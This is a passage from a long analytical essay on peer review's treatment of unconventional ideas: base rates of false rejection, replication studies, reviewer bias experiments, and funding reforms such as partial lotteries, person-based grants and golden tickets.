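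The best-known case is George Akerlof's "The Market for Lemons", which explains how a market can break down when sellers know more than buyers about a product's quality. In an essay excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Akerlof recalls that the *American Economic Review* enclosed no referee reports and told him it did not publish papers on such trivial subjects. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *On George Akerlof's "The Market for Lemons"* adds that the *Review of Economic Studies* also found the subject trivial. A referee for the *Journal of Political Economy* made nearly the opposite objection, a crude form of the base-rate argument, that "if this paper was correct, economics would be different". The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 1970, and it later won Akerlof a Nobel Prize.

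Other objections concerned style or assumptions. In *Before They Were Famous*, Klein (2010) reports that one journal found a classic paper by Robert Lucas too mathematical. The editor of another said William Sharpe's model of share prices included a "preposterous" assumption, that all investors make the same predictions. The editor was right that the assumption is false, but the model still proved useful.

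These accounts come almost entirely from the authors. Chichilnisky (1995) warns in her essay for Shepherd's companion book, *Rejected Leading Economists Ponder the Publication Process*, that the subject is so painful that "what one writes cannot be taken too seriously". She had shown that in a world of at least three countries, one country can gain by giving aid while the recipient loses, even in stable markets. By her account, one journal told her she was barking up the wrong tree and another that her results were already well known. At least one of them must have been wrong, but the referees' accounts are missing. She also believes her more innovative papers were the most likely to be rejected, but nobody could check this without a full list of her submissions.

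### Why the lists cannot give a rate

To calculate how often reviewers reject correct ideas, researchers need to know how many correct ideas reviewers saw. The lists contain only ideas that reviewers resisted and that later became famous. More than 500 scientists had won the science prizes by 2009, so Campanario's 24 are fewer than 5% of them. But he found only laureates who wrote about their rejections, and he says his results cannot be generalised to all laureates.

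The lists also lack a comparison with ordinary papers. In *How Are the Mighty Fallen*, a blog post named after the economists' study, the physicist Michael Nielsen reports Paul Krugman's estimate that journals rejected 60% of his papers on the first try. If those journals rejected 85% of everything they received, Krugman's papers were more than twice as likely to be accepted as the average submission.

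Readers of the post also pointed out that a rejected paper may have improved before it was published. One reply objected that referee reports can hardly have turned many unpublishable papers into Nobel-winning ones. That is probably right, but a report could still turn an unconvincing account of a great idea into a convincing one. Researchers would have to compare the rejected manuscripts with the published versions to see how much they had improved. In at least six of Campanario's cases, a journal that had first objected to the paper eventually published it, sometimes after changes and sometimes because the authors argued their case.

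The lists could also make false rejection look rarer than it is, because if an author gave up after a rejection and nobody rediscovered the idea, the rejection won't be reported in a Nobel lecture.

### N-rays, polywater and cold fusion

Experts have also doubted many unconventional claims that turned out to be wrong. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by watching a faint light become slightly brighter. Dozens of scientists, most of them French, also reported seeing the effect, but leading physicists in Britain and Germany could not. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory. In the dark, Wood secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread out the rays, and Blondlot went on reporting the same measurements.

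Polywater, which made the editorial board at Shechtman's bureau so cautious, came from Soviet chemists in the 1960s. Boris Deryagin and his colleagues reported that water condensed in very thin tubes was denser and more viscous than ordinary water. Laboratories in Britain and the United States also produced it. In 1970, Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto analysed samples at Bell Laboratories and found large amounts of sodium and other impurities. Rousseau later showed that human sweat had a similar infrared spectrum. Deryagin withdrew the claim in 1973.

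In March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and measured more heat than they could explain by chemistry. Ordinary deuterium fusion releases nearly a trillion neutrons a second for each watt of heat, enough to endanger anyone nearby. Teams at several laboratories repeated the experiment with better controls and found neither the neutrons nor any convincing extra heat. A team funded by Google tried again and reported in *Nature* in 2019 that it found no evidence of the effect.

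A reviewer reading the first reports of N-rays and polywater could not easily have distinguished them from claims that later succeeded. Both had more independent support in their early years than Wegener's theory of continental drift did. Researchers settled the matter with experiments designed to give a different result if the claim was false, such as Wood's removal of the prism from the N-ray apparatus or Shechtman's test for twinned crystals.

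These failures are as unrepresentative as the successes. All three claims were published in journals and attracted enough attention for other scientists to refute them, whereas most wrong ideas disappear without being tested. A list of three famous failures and three famous successes would give a base rate of 50% only because someone chose three of each.

### What it would take to estimate the base rate

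Researchers have estimated base rates for some more ordinary kinds of claims. In a 2012 Cochrane review, Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues examined 743 publicly funded clinical trials and found that new treatments did better than established ones slightly more than half the time. In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues had researchers bet on whether published psychology results would replicate. From the betting prices, they estimated that the typical hypothesis had about a 9% chance of being true before anyone tested it.

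The gap between the two figures shows how much the base rate depends on the kind of claim. Neither can substitute for the rate among claims that contradict accepted views, because doctors usually test a new treatment in a large trial only after it has shown promise, and psychologists' hypotheses may be unlikely without contradicting any established theory.

The clinical trials show how to build a better sample, because the reviewers identified them without first looking for successes. To build a similar sample of unconventional claims, a funder or group of journals would have to list every submission as it arrived. People with no part in the decision would then classify each claim as conventional or unconventional before anyone knew the outcome. The list would have to include desk-rejected manuscripts, which made up 722 of the 946 rejections at the three medical journals that Siler and colleagues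 studied, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014).

Someone would also have to test the rejected claims, or at least a random sample of them, because most would otherwise stay unresolved. If 5 of 1,000 rejected claims proved right, 95 proved wrong and nobody tested the other 900, the share of correct claims could be anywhere from 0.5% to 90.5%.

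The sample would need to be large. If researchers tested 400 unconventional claims and 20 were correct, the estimated base rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 7%. But if reviewers had rejected 4 of those 20, the estimated rate of false rejection would be 20%, with an interval of about 6% to 44%. Testing 400 claims would be expensive, and some, like continental drift in 1912, could not be tested with the instruments of the time.

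### Does rejection count in an idea's favour?

People with rejected ideas often compare themselves to Wegener or Marshall, but this reference class (the set of past cases used to predict a new one) contains only successes. Such cases prove that false rejections happen, and that editors as able as Keynes and scientists as accomplished as Pauling can misjudge important work, but they don't make a rejected idea more likely to be correct.

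Suppose a journal receives 10,000 papers, 10 of which deserve a Nobel Prize, and rejects 8,000, including 5 of the 10. A rejected paper would then have a 1 in 1,600 chance of being one of the 10, compared with 1 in 1,000 for all submissions, even though a historian could write a damning article about the 5 mistakes.

Rejection would be evidence that a paper is great only if the journal rejected great papers more often than ordinary ones. In Paine and Fox's ecology survey, papers that later became highly cited had been rejected less often than others. The medical journals rejected all 14 of their most cited manuscripts, though that could have been chance. Even if the imaginary journal rejected 9 of its 10 best papers, a rejected paper would have only about a 1 in 890 chance of being one of them.

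## When reviewers accept surprising results too readily

Critics of peer review also make the opposite complaint, that journals favor surprising results too much and so publish false ones. The same reviewers can make both mistakes. The reviewer in the base-rate example rejected some correct unconventional claims but accepted even more wrong ones.

### Why surprising findings are false more often

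Many fields treat a finding as real if it is statistically significant, which usually means that a result at least as large would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. The test therefore passes about 5% of false hypotheses. Its power is the share of true hypotheses it passes, and researchers often aim for 80%. The table shows the results of testing 1,000 hypotheses at that power. The middle row uses Dreber and colleagues' estimate of the base rate in psychology.

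| Hypotheses that are true | True and significant | False and significant | Share of significant results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 9% | 72 | 46 | 39% |
| 5% | 40 | 48 | 54% |

A surprising hypothesis is one that experts thought unlikely. If their judgment is reasonably good, surprising hypotheses belong in the lower rows, where many of the significant results are false. To cut the share of false results in the bottom row to 6%, a journal would have to lower the significance threshold from 5% to about 0.26%, and studies would need nearly twice as many participants to keep the same power.

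It is hard to prove that reviewers accept surprising results too readily, because such results should replicate less often even if reviewers hold every paper to the same threshold.

### What the large replication projects found

In a replication, researchers repeat a published study with new data. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the 97 studies that had originally found an effect, 35 (36%) again produced a significant result in the same direction. If all the original effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have done so.

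Findings that raters considered more surprising replicated less often, with a correlation of −0.244 between surprise and replication. If the same correlation held when the findings were split into halves by surprise, about 24% of the more surprising half and 48% of the less surprising half would have replicated. The correlation estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.42 to −0.05, and it is one of many that the project calculated.

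Part of the link between surprise and failed replication may reflect differences between fields. Only 25% of the social psychology findings replicated, compared with 50% of those in cognitive psychology, where experiments more often measure each person repeatedly. If raters found social psychology more surprising, surprise would appear to predict failure overall even if the two were unrelated within either field. The strength of the original evidence predicted replication somewhat better than surprise did. When the original p-value was below 0.001, 63% of findings replicated, but when it was above 0.04, only 2 of 11 did.

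The largest recent project is SCORE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. By the usual criterion of a significant result in the same direction, 49% of the papers replicated. Twelve other criteria gave rates between 29% and 75%. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting replicability challenge round 2 results* reports similar replication rates, 52% and 55%, for two sets of claims in a related prediction competition. These claims may overlap with SCORE's.

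Tyner and colleagues did not examine whether surprising claims failed more often, and an overall replication rate can't show whether they did. Suppose every true finding replicates and every false one fails. With 80% power and a 5% significance threshold, a replication rate of 49% would mean that only about 6% of the hypotheses tested were true. But if researchers tried several analyses and reported the best one, false hypotheses might reach significance 20% of the time, and the same replication rate would mean that about 20% were true. Journals may therefore have published too many results that were unlikely to be true from the start, or too many that were loosely analysed. A failed replication also doesn't prove that the original claim was false, since the new study may have differed in some way that mattered.

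### Are papers that fail to replicate more interesting?

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations of 80 papers from three replication projects in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had received on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap persisted after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations of the nonreplicable papers mentioned the failure.

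Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is interesting. They acknowledge that they can't test this, and they had no data on rejected manuscripts. The citation gap between papers that failed to replicate and papers that replicated also depends on the sample. In the psychology project alone, it was small and not statistically significant, as Yang, Youyou and Uzzi had found in 2020.

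Nobody seems to have published a full reanalysis, but the statistician Andrew Gelman criticised the study in a 2024 blog post with the same title, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*. The press release had claimed that papers that fail to replicate are cited "153 times more", when the study found 153 more citations. Gelman also agreed with a correspondent, Carol Ting, that researchers should not call a paper "nonreplicable" just because one replication missed a p-value threshold. A reader of the post pointed out that the citation gap could arise even if reviewers applied uniform standards, because strange results attract more attention and are also more likely to be flukes.

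### Could reviewers have known?

The charge that reviewers are too lenient would be stronger if experts could tell from a paper that its result would not replicate. Researchers have tested this with prediction markets like the one Dreber and colleagues ran, in which the betting price serves as a group forecast. Twardy (2021) summarises a pooled analysis by Michael Gordon and colleagues in which markets correctly predicted the outcomes of 73% of 103 replications. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two methods of collecting human forecasts in SCORE were right 76% and 78% of the time, though that test covered only 37 replications.

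A smaller study was less encouraging. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.69. The correlation for the average survey answer was only 0.26, and the interval included zero.

Forecasters may get much of their accuracy from the statistics in the paper. Twardy notes that a simple model based on p-values does nearly as well as the markets. But Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that market prices still predicted replication after adjusting for the original study's power, so forecasters probably also considered whether the claim was plausible.

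Referees have a harder job than these forecasters. A journal consults two or three people rather than a market, and asks them to judge importance and presentation as well as reliability. Referees also often can't check the analysis. SCORE found that data were available for only 24% of 600 published papers.

Using such forecasts to screen papers would also mean rejecting some that would replicate. Suppose a journal has 200 papers, half of which would replicate, and forecasters are right about three-quarters of each half. If the journal rejects every paper they expect to fail, it rejects 75 that would have failed and 25 that would have replicated. Those 25 would probably include a disproportionate number of surprising papers, because forecasters have reason to doubt them.

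### Same manuscript, different results

Two experiments tested directly whether a paper's results change reviewers' opinion of it. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney asked 75 reviewers from a behaviour-analysis journal to judge a manuscript about whether rewards reduce people's interest in an activity. Behaviour analysts use rewards to change behaviour, so most would have expected rewards not to reduce interest. All the reviewers saw the same procedures, but Mahoney varied the results and left them out for some reviewers.

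In Mahoney's experiment, reviewers rated the methods much lower when the results went against their own theoretical view. They were also more likely to notice a mistake that Mahoney had accidentally left in the manuscript. Each of the five versions of the manuscript had only about 15 reviewers, and those who read the same version often disagreed. Still, the experiment is evidence against the claim that reviewers welcome surprise, because these reviewers were too lenient with the results they expected.

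The European Association of Science Editors' *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes a larger experiment by Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues (2010) at two orthopaedics journals. They wrote two versions of an invented clinical trial, one in which the treatments differed in effect and one in which they did not. Of the 210 reviewers, 97% of those who read the positive version recommended publication, compared with 80% of those who read the other.

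Emerson and colleagues had also planted errors in both versions. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version. They rated the identical methods sections 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the no-difference version. A positive result seems to have made reviewers less critical.

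Science News' *Journal bias* presented this as a preference for novelty, but a positive result is not necessarily surprising. Researchers usually run a trial because they hope that one treatment is better, so the null result may have surprised the reviewers more.

A preference among reviewers also may not affect what a journal publishes. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real submissions and found no statistically significant preference for positive results after adjusting for study quality and other characteristics. The odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.96, which is compatible with no preference but also with odds nearly twice as high.

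### Bem's evidence for precognition

In 2011 the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal in its field, published nine experiments in which Daryl Bem claimed to show that people can sense future events. In the first, students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the position only after they had guessed. When the pictures were erotic, students were right 53.1% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. Other experiments reversed the order of standard psychological tests, for example by having participants practise words after a memory test on them. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

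The editors, Charles Judd and Bertram Gawronski, wrote in an accompanying note that the findings conflicted with their own beliefs about causation, but that the paper had passed the journal's usual review. They deliberately held it to the same standard as other papers, despite its conclusion.

A low prior probability alone does not explain why the reviewers should have been more suspicious. A significant result at 80% power and a 5% threshold multiplies the odds in favour of a claim by 0.8/0.05 = 16. Eight such results and one failure multiply the odds by about 900 million, so a reader who had put the odds against precognition at a million to one should have ended up nearly certain that it was real.

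The calculation fails if the real false-positive rate is not 5%. In the same year, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed that a few common liberties, such as choosing among several outcome measures and adding participants until a result is significant, can together raise that rate to about 60%. Each success then multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, and all nine experiments together multiply them by about 5. The odds would still be 200,000 to 1 against precognition.

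In the same issue of the journal, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues argued that Bem had presented exploratory analyses as planned tests. Their criticism applied to much of psychology, and reviewers who did the same in their own work had little reason to object when Bem did it.

The journal then refused a paper in which Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French reported three failed attempts to replicate one of the experiments. Its reason was that it did not publish straightforward replications, but in 2012 it did publish a larger set of failed replications by Jeff Galak and colleagues. In 2023 Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues reported a repeat of Bem's first experiment with more than 2,000 participants, using procedures that believers and sceptics had agreed in advance. Participants guessed correctly 49.9% of the time.

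### Surprising results and unfamiliar methods

Bem's paper suggests how peer review could both penalize novelty and accept surprising results too readily. Reviewers may accept a surprising result if it comes from methods they know, because they can check each step against their field's usual rules. When the method or theoretical framework is unfamiliar, they have no such rules to apply and may reject sound work.

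Several historical cases fit this account. Shechtman used electron diffraction, a standard technique, and *Physical Review Letters* quickly accepted a clear paper on his crystal, whose symmetry was thought impossible. American geologists, by contrast, objected to Wegener's reasoning as well as his conclusions. But Bem's eminence as a psychologist may also have helped him, and crystallographers resisted Shechtman's result even though they knew the technique.

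Records of journal decisions also offer only indirect support. The 49 journals that preferred novel manuscripts had a stronger preference for manuscripts that were conventional overall, but we can't tell from a reference list whether the method or the result was new. The replication projects measured surprise or citations, not how familiar the methods were, and covered only work that journals had accepted. At the medical school, reviewers judged proposals that had no results, so the experiment can't show whether they would have favored a surprising finding.

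Only two experiments, Mahoney's and one by Emerson and colleagues, held the methods constant while changing the results, and neither included an unfamiliar method. Mahoney's findings are a problem for the reconciliation, because his reviewers knew the methods and still resisted results they disliked. But those results threatened the reviewers' own approach, whereas few social psychologists had built their work on the impossibility of precognition. Reviewers may accept surprising results more readily when the results don't threaten their own work.

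To test the account properly, researchers would have to send reviewers both expected and surprising results, with each kind coming from both familiar and unfamiliar methods. If they used real studies that other teams had already tried to replicate but whose replication results were not yet public, they could also count how many sound papers the reviewers rejected and how many unsound ones they accepted.

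## Trials of lotteries, person-based grants and other remedies

Funders have begun to change how they choose projects, although the size and causes of the novelty penalty remain unsettled. Their remedies address different possible causes. A partial lottery picks at random among proposals that have passed expert screening, which prevents reviewers from penalizing novelty in the final choice. A person-based grant funds a researcher for the long term rather than a specified project, so the researcher doesn't have to persuade a panel that each new idea will work. A golden ticket, which lets one reviewer select a proposal for funding, or a programme manager with discretion can save a proposal that divides reviewers and would be rejected on its average score.

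### How funders draw lots

Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues describe in *Research funder's handbook* how four funders ran partial lotteries up to about 2022. The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first public funder to try one, in 2013. Its Explorer Grants pay NZ$150,000 for early ideas that could transform health research. Three reviewers read each anonymous proposal and decide, without scoring it, whether the idea is transformative (normally by unanimous vote) and whether it is viable (by majority). Proposals that pass get random numbers, and the council funds them in that order until the money runs out.

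In 2017, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation added a lottery to Experiment!, its funding scheme for risky ideas. In each round, a jury of 8 to 10 researchers identified 45 to 85 fundable proposals and usually chose 15 to 20 of them for grants. Staff and jurors then drew an equal number at random from all the fundable proposals, including the jury's choices. A proposal selected both ways received one grant. Because the drawn proposals were a random sample of the fundable ones, comparing them with the jury's choices could show whether the jury had picked the best.

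The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a draw only to break ties. In a 2019 pilot with fellowships for young researchers, 12 of 296 proposals went into a draw and 8 of them won.

| Scheme | Started | Proposals in the draw | Proposals that reviewers choose directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, Explorer Grants | 2013 | All that pass screening | None |
| Volkswagen Foundation, Experiment! | 2017 (ended 2020) | All that pass screening | Usually 15 to 20 a round |
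| Switzerland, Postdoc.Mobility | 2019 | Near-ties at the funding line | All other winners |
| Austria, 1000 Ideas | 2019 | Fundable proposals the jury did not choose | Up to 12 a round |
| British Academy, Small Research Grants | 2022 | All that pass screening | None |

The New Zealand, Volkswagen and Austrian schemes also hid applicants' names from reviewers, asked for short proposals and welcomed ideas without pilot data. If they fund more unusual work than other schemes, these features may be the reason, rather than the lottery.

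### Effects on applicants and costs

The best-measured effect of a draw is on who applies. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the number of applicants rose by about 70% after the draw began, and the latest round received more than 1,100 applications. About 60% of applicants pass the quality threshold and enter the draw.

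Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared applications to the scheme with those to two of the Academy's fellowship programmes before and after the switch, because applications might have risen without it. They found that the switch led about 500 more people a year to apply, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. They suggest that a larger pool of applicants could broaden the range of ideas, but they measured the applicants' characteristics and not their ideas.

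The Academy also reports more diverse winners, but most of that change came from a more diverse pool of applicants. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made 13% of applications and won 11% of awards before the draw was introduced, compared with 19% and 17% afterwards. Their share of awards was about 0.85 times their share of applications before and 0.89 times after, so their chances relative to other applicants barely changed. A draw gives every entrant the same chance, so any remaining gap must come from screening or from chance.

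Funders also hoped to save effort, with mixed results. In a survey of New Zealand applicants, 75% said the draw had not reduced the time they spent on their proposals, probably because they still had to pass the screening. The council's staff reported less administrative work. The Volkswagen jury was glad to avoid fine distinctions between good proposals, but its overall workload did not fall.

More applicants can also cancel out a saving. If a scheme funds 20% of applications, and applications rise by 70% while the number of grants stays the same, the success rate falls to about 12%. Researchers then write 8.5 applications for each grant instead of 5, and reviewers must screen the extra applications. The Swiss pilot did not attract more applicants, perhaps because its draw affected so few of them.

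### Do draws fund more novel work?

Neither the British Academy studies nor the evaluations of these schemes that Bendiscioli and colleagues describe measured the novelty of the proposals or of the research that followed. The closest evidence is from surveys of Volkswagen grant winners, in which 84% agreed that the draw encourages risky proposals and 80% that it raises the chance of funding risky research. But the two surveys of researchers funded since the draw began had only 25 respondents each, and neither included unsuccessful applicants. The winners were also giving opinions about the procedure, and they did not know whether the jury or the draw had selected them.

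After the first round of the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, the jury found the applications still somewhat conservative and "too safe". However, one board member noticed that none of the biomedical proposals she read had preliminary results, unlike proposals to the fund's other schemes.

A draw held after screening can also leave part of a novelty penalty in place. Suppose a funder has money for 30 grants and receives 100 novel and 100 conventional proposals of equal quality. Reviewers who penalize novelty pass 20 of the novel proposals and 40 of the conventional ones. If the reviewers then choose the winners and penalize novelty again, they might fund 5 novel and 25 conventional proposals. A draw among the 60 that passed would fund about 10 novel and 20 conventional. That would double the number of novel proposals funded, but a novel proposal would still be only half as likely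 to win as an equally good conventional one.

How a scheme screens proposals may therefore matter more than the draw. At the medical school, reviewers marked down only the most novel fifth of proposals. If such proposals fail the screening, a draw can't help them. New Zealand's reviewers must agree that an idea is transformative before it can enter the draw, which should favour novel work, provided the reviewers can recognize it. The Swiss draw can help much less, because it decided the outcome for only 4% of proposals.

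Researchers could use the Volkswagen Foundation's records to test directly for a novelty penalty. They could count the new keyword pairs in each fundable proposal and check whether the proposals the jury chose had fewer than those drawn by lottery. The foundation funded 117 projects in the four rounds with a draw, or about 60 in each group, so the test would reliably detect only a difference in novelty of about half a standard deviation or more.

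### The case for and against randomisation

Supporters of lotteries argue that panels already choose among good proposals partly by chance. Wang cites Graves and colleagues, who resampled reviewers' scores for 2,705 Australian grant applications. Of the 620 that won funding, 59% would sometimes have lost with different reviewers. Wang also describes a natural experiment at the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which used stimulus money to fund 165 projects that had missed the funding line. Their citation impact per dollar did not differ measurably from that of 458 projects above the line, although the study could not establish that the two groups were equal.

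An openly random choice also can't favour a famous name or a fashionable topic. Applicants who lose a draw know that reviewers thought their work deserved money, so losing may hurt less than being rejected on merit. A draw helps researchers study funding, because winners and losers of the same draw differ only by chance. The Swiss foundation plans to compare their careers.

Opponents of lotteries argue that scientists should earn recognition on merit, and that admitting reviewers can't distinguish between good proposals could weaken public trust in peer review. They also say that reading and debating proposals helps a field maintain its standards. Some worry that winning by lot could harm a scientist's reputation, as did 48% of the Volkswagen grant holders. The German and Austrian funders therefore never reveal who won by lot. The Swiss foundation tells applicants because it considers openness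 more important.

The most serious objection to lotteries is that they ignore some information in reviewers' scores. In Wang's data on rejected machine learning papers, choosing those with the highest mean scores gave later citations 6.63 percentile points higher than a lottery would have, when the extra places equalled 10% of accepted papers (95% interval 4.11 to 8.66). The difference would probably be smaller for a typical funder's draw, because funders remove the weak proposals first, while Wang's lottery included every eligible rejected paper.

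Uncertainty about quality does not by itself justify a lottery. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove that a funder that knows the probabilities linking scores to quality can always do at least as well without one. The expected value of a lottery is an average of the expected values of the sets of proposals it might select, so it can't be higher than that of the best set. If two proposals have the same expected value, choosing between them by coin toss doesn't change the expected quality.

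This proof doesn't affect other reasons for using a lottery, such as saving time, treating applicants equally and collecting data. It also doesn't apply when a funder can't assign probabilities. Franzoni calls this situation "radical uncertainty", and it is most likely with really new ideas.

### When a draw passes over a better proposal

Most funders that use draws set a quality threshold and give every proposal above it the same chance. Goldberg and colleagues object that the draw can pick a proposal over one that is clearly better. Suppose a funder has one grant and three proposals, each with a range of plausible quality, such as the range from its lowest score to its highest.

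| Proposal | Range of scores | Chance in a plain draw | Chance in a draw between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 to 9 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 6 to 8 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| C | 3 to 5 | 1/3 | 0 |

If the threshold is low enough to admit all three proposals, C wins a third of the time, even though its best score is below the others' worst scores. Their method prevents this because the funder can't choose a proposal without also choosing every proposal whose range lies entirely above it.

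The method then sets each proposal's chance of selection to give the funder the best possible result in the worst case. The ranges of A and B overlap, so either could be the best proposal. A funder that always chooses A never gets the best proposal if B is best. A draw between A and B gives it a one-in-two chance whichever is best, compared with one in three under the plain draw. With many proposals and grants, the method considers every ranking that the ranges allow. It then maximises the number of truly top proposals the funder can expect to get under the least favourable ranking.

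The Swiss foundation's newer procedure avoids the problem with C differently. It estimates a range for each proposal and draws lots only among those whose range includes the funding line. Any two of these ranges overlap, so neither proposal is clearly better than the other. But Goldberg and colleagues show that this procedure doesn't always give the best result in the worst case. In simulations based on reviews from the Swiss foundation and two machine learning conferences, their own method did better in the worst case and about as well on average.

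Goldberg and colleagues allow a funder to widen the ranges to reflect known prejudices, so a funder could use them to correct for a novelty penalty. If experiments showed that reviewers take up to one point off novel proposals, a novel proposal's range of 5 to 6 would become 5 to 7, which might be enough to put it in the draw. It is hard to know how much to add, because the medical-school estimates of the penalty varied so much with the controls used.

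Thresholds create another problem, because a tiny change in one score can move a proposal into or out of the draw. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found in real review data that changing a single review by one point could change an applicant's chance of success by more than 0.3 under existing designs. They propose a draw in which the chance rises steadily with the score:

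chance = w × score + b, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1.

The funder chooses w, and b takes whatever value makes the chances add up to the number of grants. Suppose four proposals score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the funder has two grants. If w is 2, b must be −0.6, and the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. If the second proposal's score rises to 0.5, b becomes −0.7 and the chances become 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. A small change in a score therefore changes the chances only slightly. A lower w makes the outcome more random, and a higher w brings it closer to ordinary ranking.

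This design gives a novel proposal with an unfairly low score some chance of winning, but a smaller one than it deserves. Goldberg and colleagues tested both designs on past or simulated reviews, not in a live competition.

### Funding people instead of projects

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, researchers avoid unorthodox questions because a panel has to approve each project in advance. Person-based grants remove that requirement. Mario Capecchi took a similar freedom with an ordinary NIH grant. It was meant for two other projects, but he put most of his effort into the gene work that reviewers had rejected. He later wrote that if he hadn't obtained strong results in time, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly.

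The main evidence on person-based grants comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which studied investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biomedical research. The institute chooses "people, not projects". It appoints investigators for five years, usually renews the appointment at least once, tolerates early failure and gives detailed feedback. A typical NIH project grant lasted three years and was harder to renew after a failure.

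The researchers compared Howard Hughes investigators with NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had similar records and had won prestigious early-career prizes. They summarise the results in a later essay, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2012), in *NIH Peer Review*. After their appointment, the Howard Hughes investigators published more highly cited papers than the comparison group, and their advantage was larger at higher citation levels. They also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjustment for the papers' age.

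Unlike the lottery evaluations, this study examined novelty. The Howard Hughes investigators' papers used newer keywords than those of the comparison group, and their keywords were more likely to change after the appointment. A wider range of journals also cited their work. These differences, along with the extra hits and failures, suggest that the investigators tried riskier ideas. The two groups published similar numbers of highly cited papers for about the first three years, and the investigators published more only after four or five.

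The institute did not choose its investigators at random, however, and matching can only adjust for what the researchers could observe. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the appointments, but the institute may have noticed promise that publication records did not yet show. Azoulay and colleagues argue that the extra failures count against this explanation, since rising stars should not fail more often. But the failures are a count of papers, and if an appointment brought more money and staff, a laboratory could publish more hits and more failures. More money would not so easily explain the change in keywords.

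Even if the appointments caused the improvement, the study can't separate the effects of long-term funding, freedom, feedback and tolerance of failure. Azoulay and colleagues also doubt that the results would hold for scientists in general, because the institute appoints only exceptionally promising ones. A public agency has less freedom to copy the institute, since it must spread money across many institutions and justify its choices to politicians.

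NIH has tried partial versions of person-based grants. Its MERIT awards, which began in 1987, extend some project grants by up to five years, but they go to applicants with top scores under the usual criteria. NIH also gives five-year Pioneer Awards to about 15 scientists a year for bold ideas. Azoulay and colleagues point out that Pioneer winners can't renew their awards and must compete for ordinary grants afterward, so they still have reason to fear failure. Azoulay's team suggests a renewable grant of perhaps ten years, with a review after five.

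Funding people instead of projects could also shift the novelty penalty from proposals to applicants. Applicants to the European Research Council with a record of highly novel papers were less likely to win, so a panel that judges only people might exclude them for longer. NIH could test this by assigning the new rules to a random subset of its review committees and comparing the results with those of the rest, as Azoulay and colleagues recommend for any reform.

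### Golden tickets

Wang reports that the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used golden tickets in its Villum Experiment since 2017, letting each reviewer guarantee funding for one proposal per round. A 2026 study of the scheme by Bloch and colleagues used interviews and surveys to examine how grant holders saw risk, but did not compare the grant holders' results with those of other projects. The NSF's technology directorate described a similar rule in 2023, and the agency's 2027 budget request proposes trials.

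Reviewers would have plenty of chances to use a ticket. In Swiss data that Wang examined, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals (22%) had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line. But reviewers seem reluctant to use one. Each member of the Austrian jury had a ticket in the first round of 1000 Ideas, and nobody used it. The fund then required two members to combine their tickets, and again nobody did. The Volkswagen jury had a similar rule and used it in only a few cases. Jurors may have persuaded their colleagues without needing a ticket, or they may not have wanted to overrule them.

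Wang compared ways of ranking rejected ICLR papers and found that ranking by mean score did better than ranking by lone support, by 7.75 citation percentile points. This gives some reason to doubt that using tickets would select better work. Wang could not trace 30% of the papers, but the mean score also did better under each of three assumptions about them, including that they all belonged at the bottom of the citation ranking.

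However, ICLR's reviewers did not have golden tickets. A reviewer who can save only one proposal must choose among several favourites, and may use knowledge that the scores don't contain. Villum Fonden could use its own records to test whether reviewers with real tickets find better work, including rare breakthroughs that average citations would miss, but it would need a fair comparison group for the proposals they rescued.

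### Programme managers with discretion

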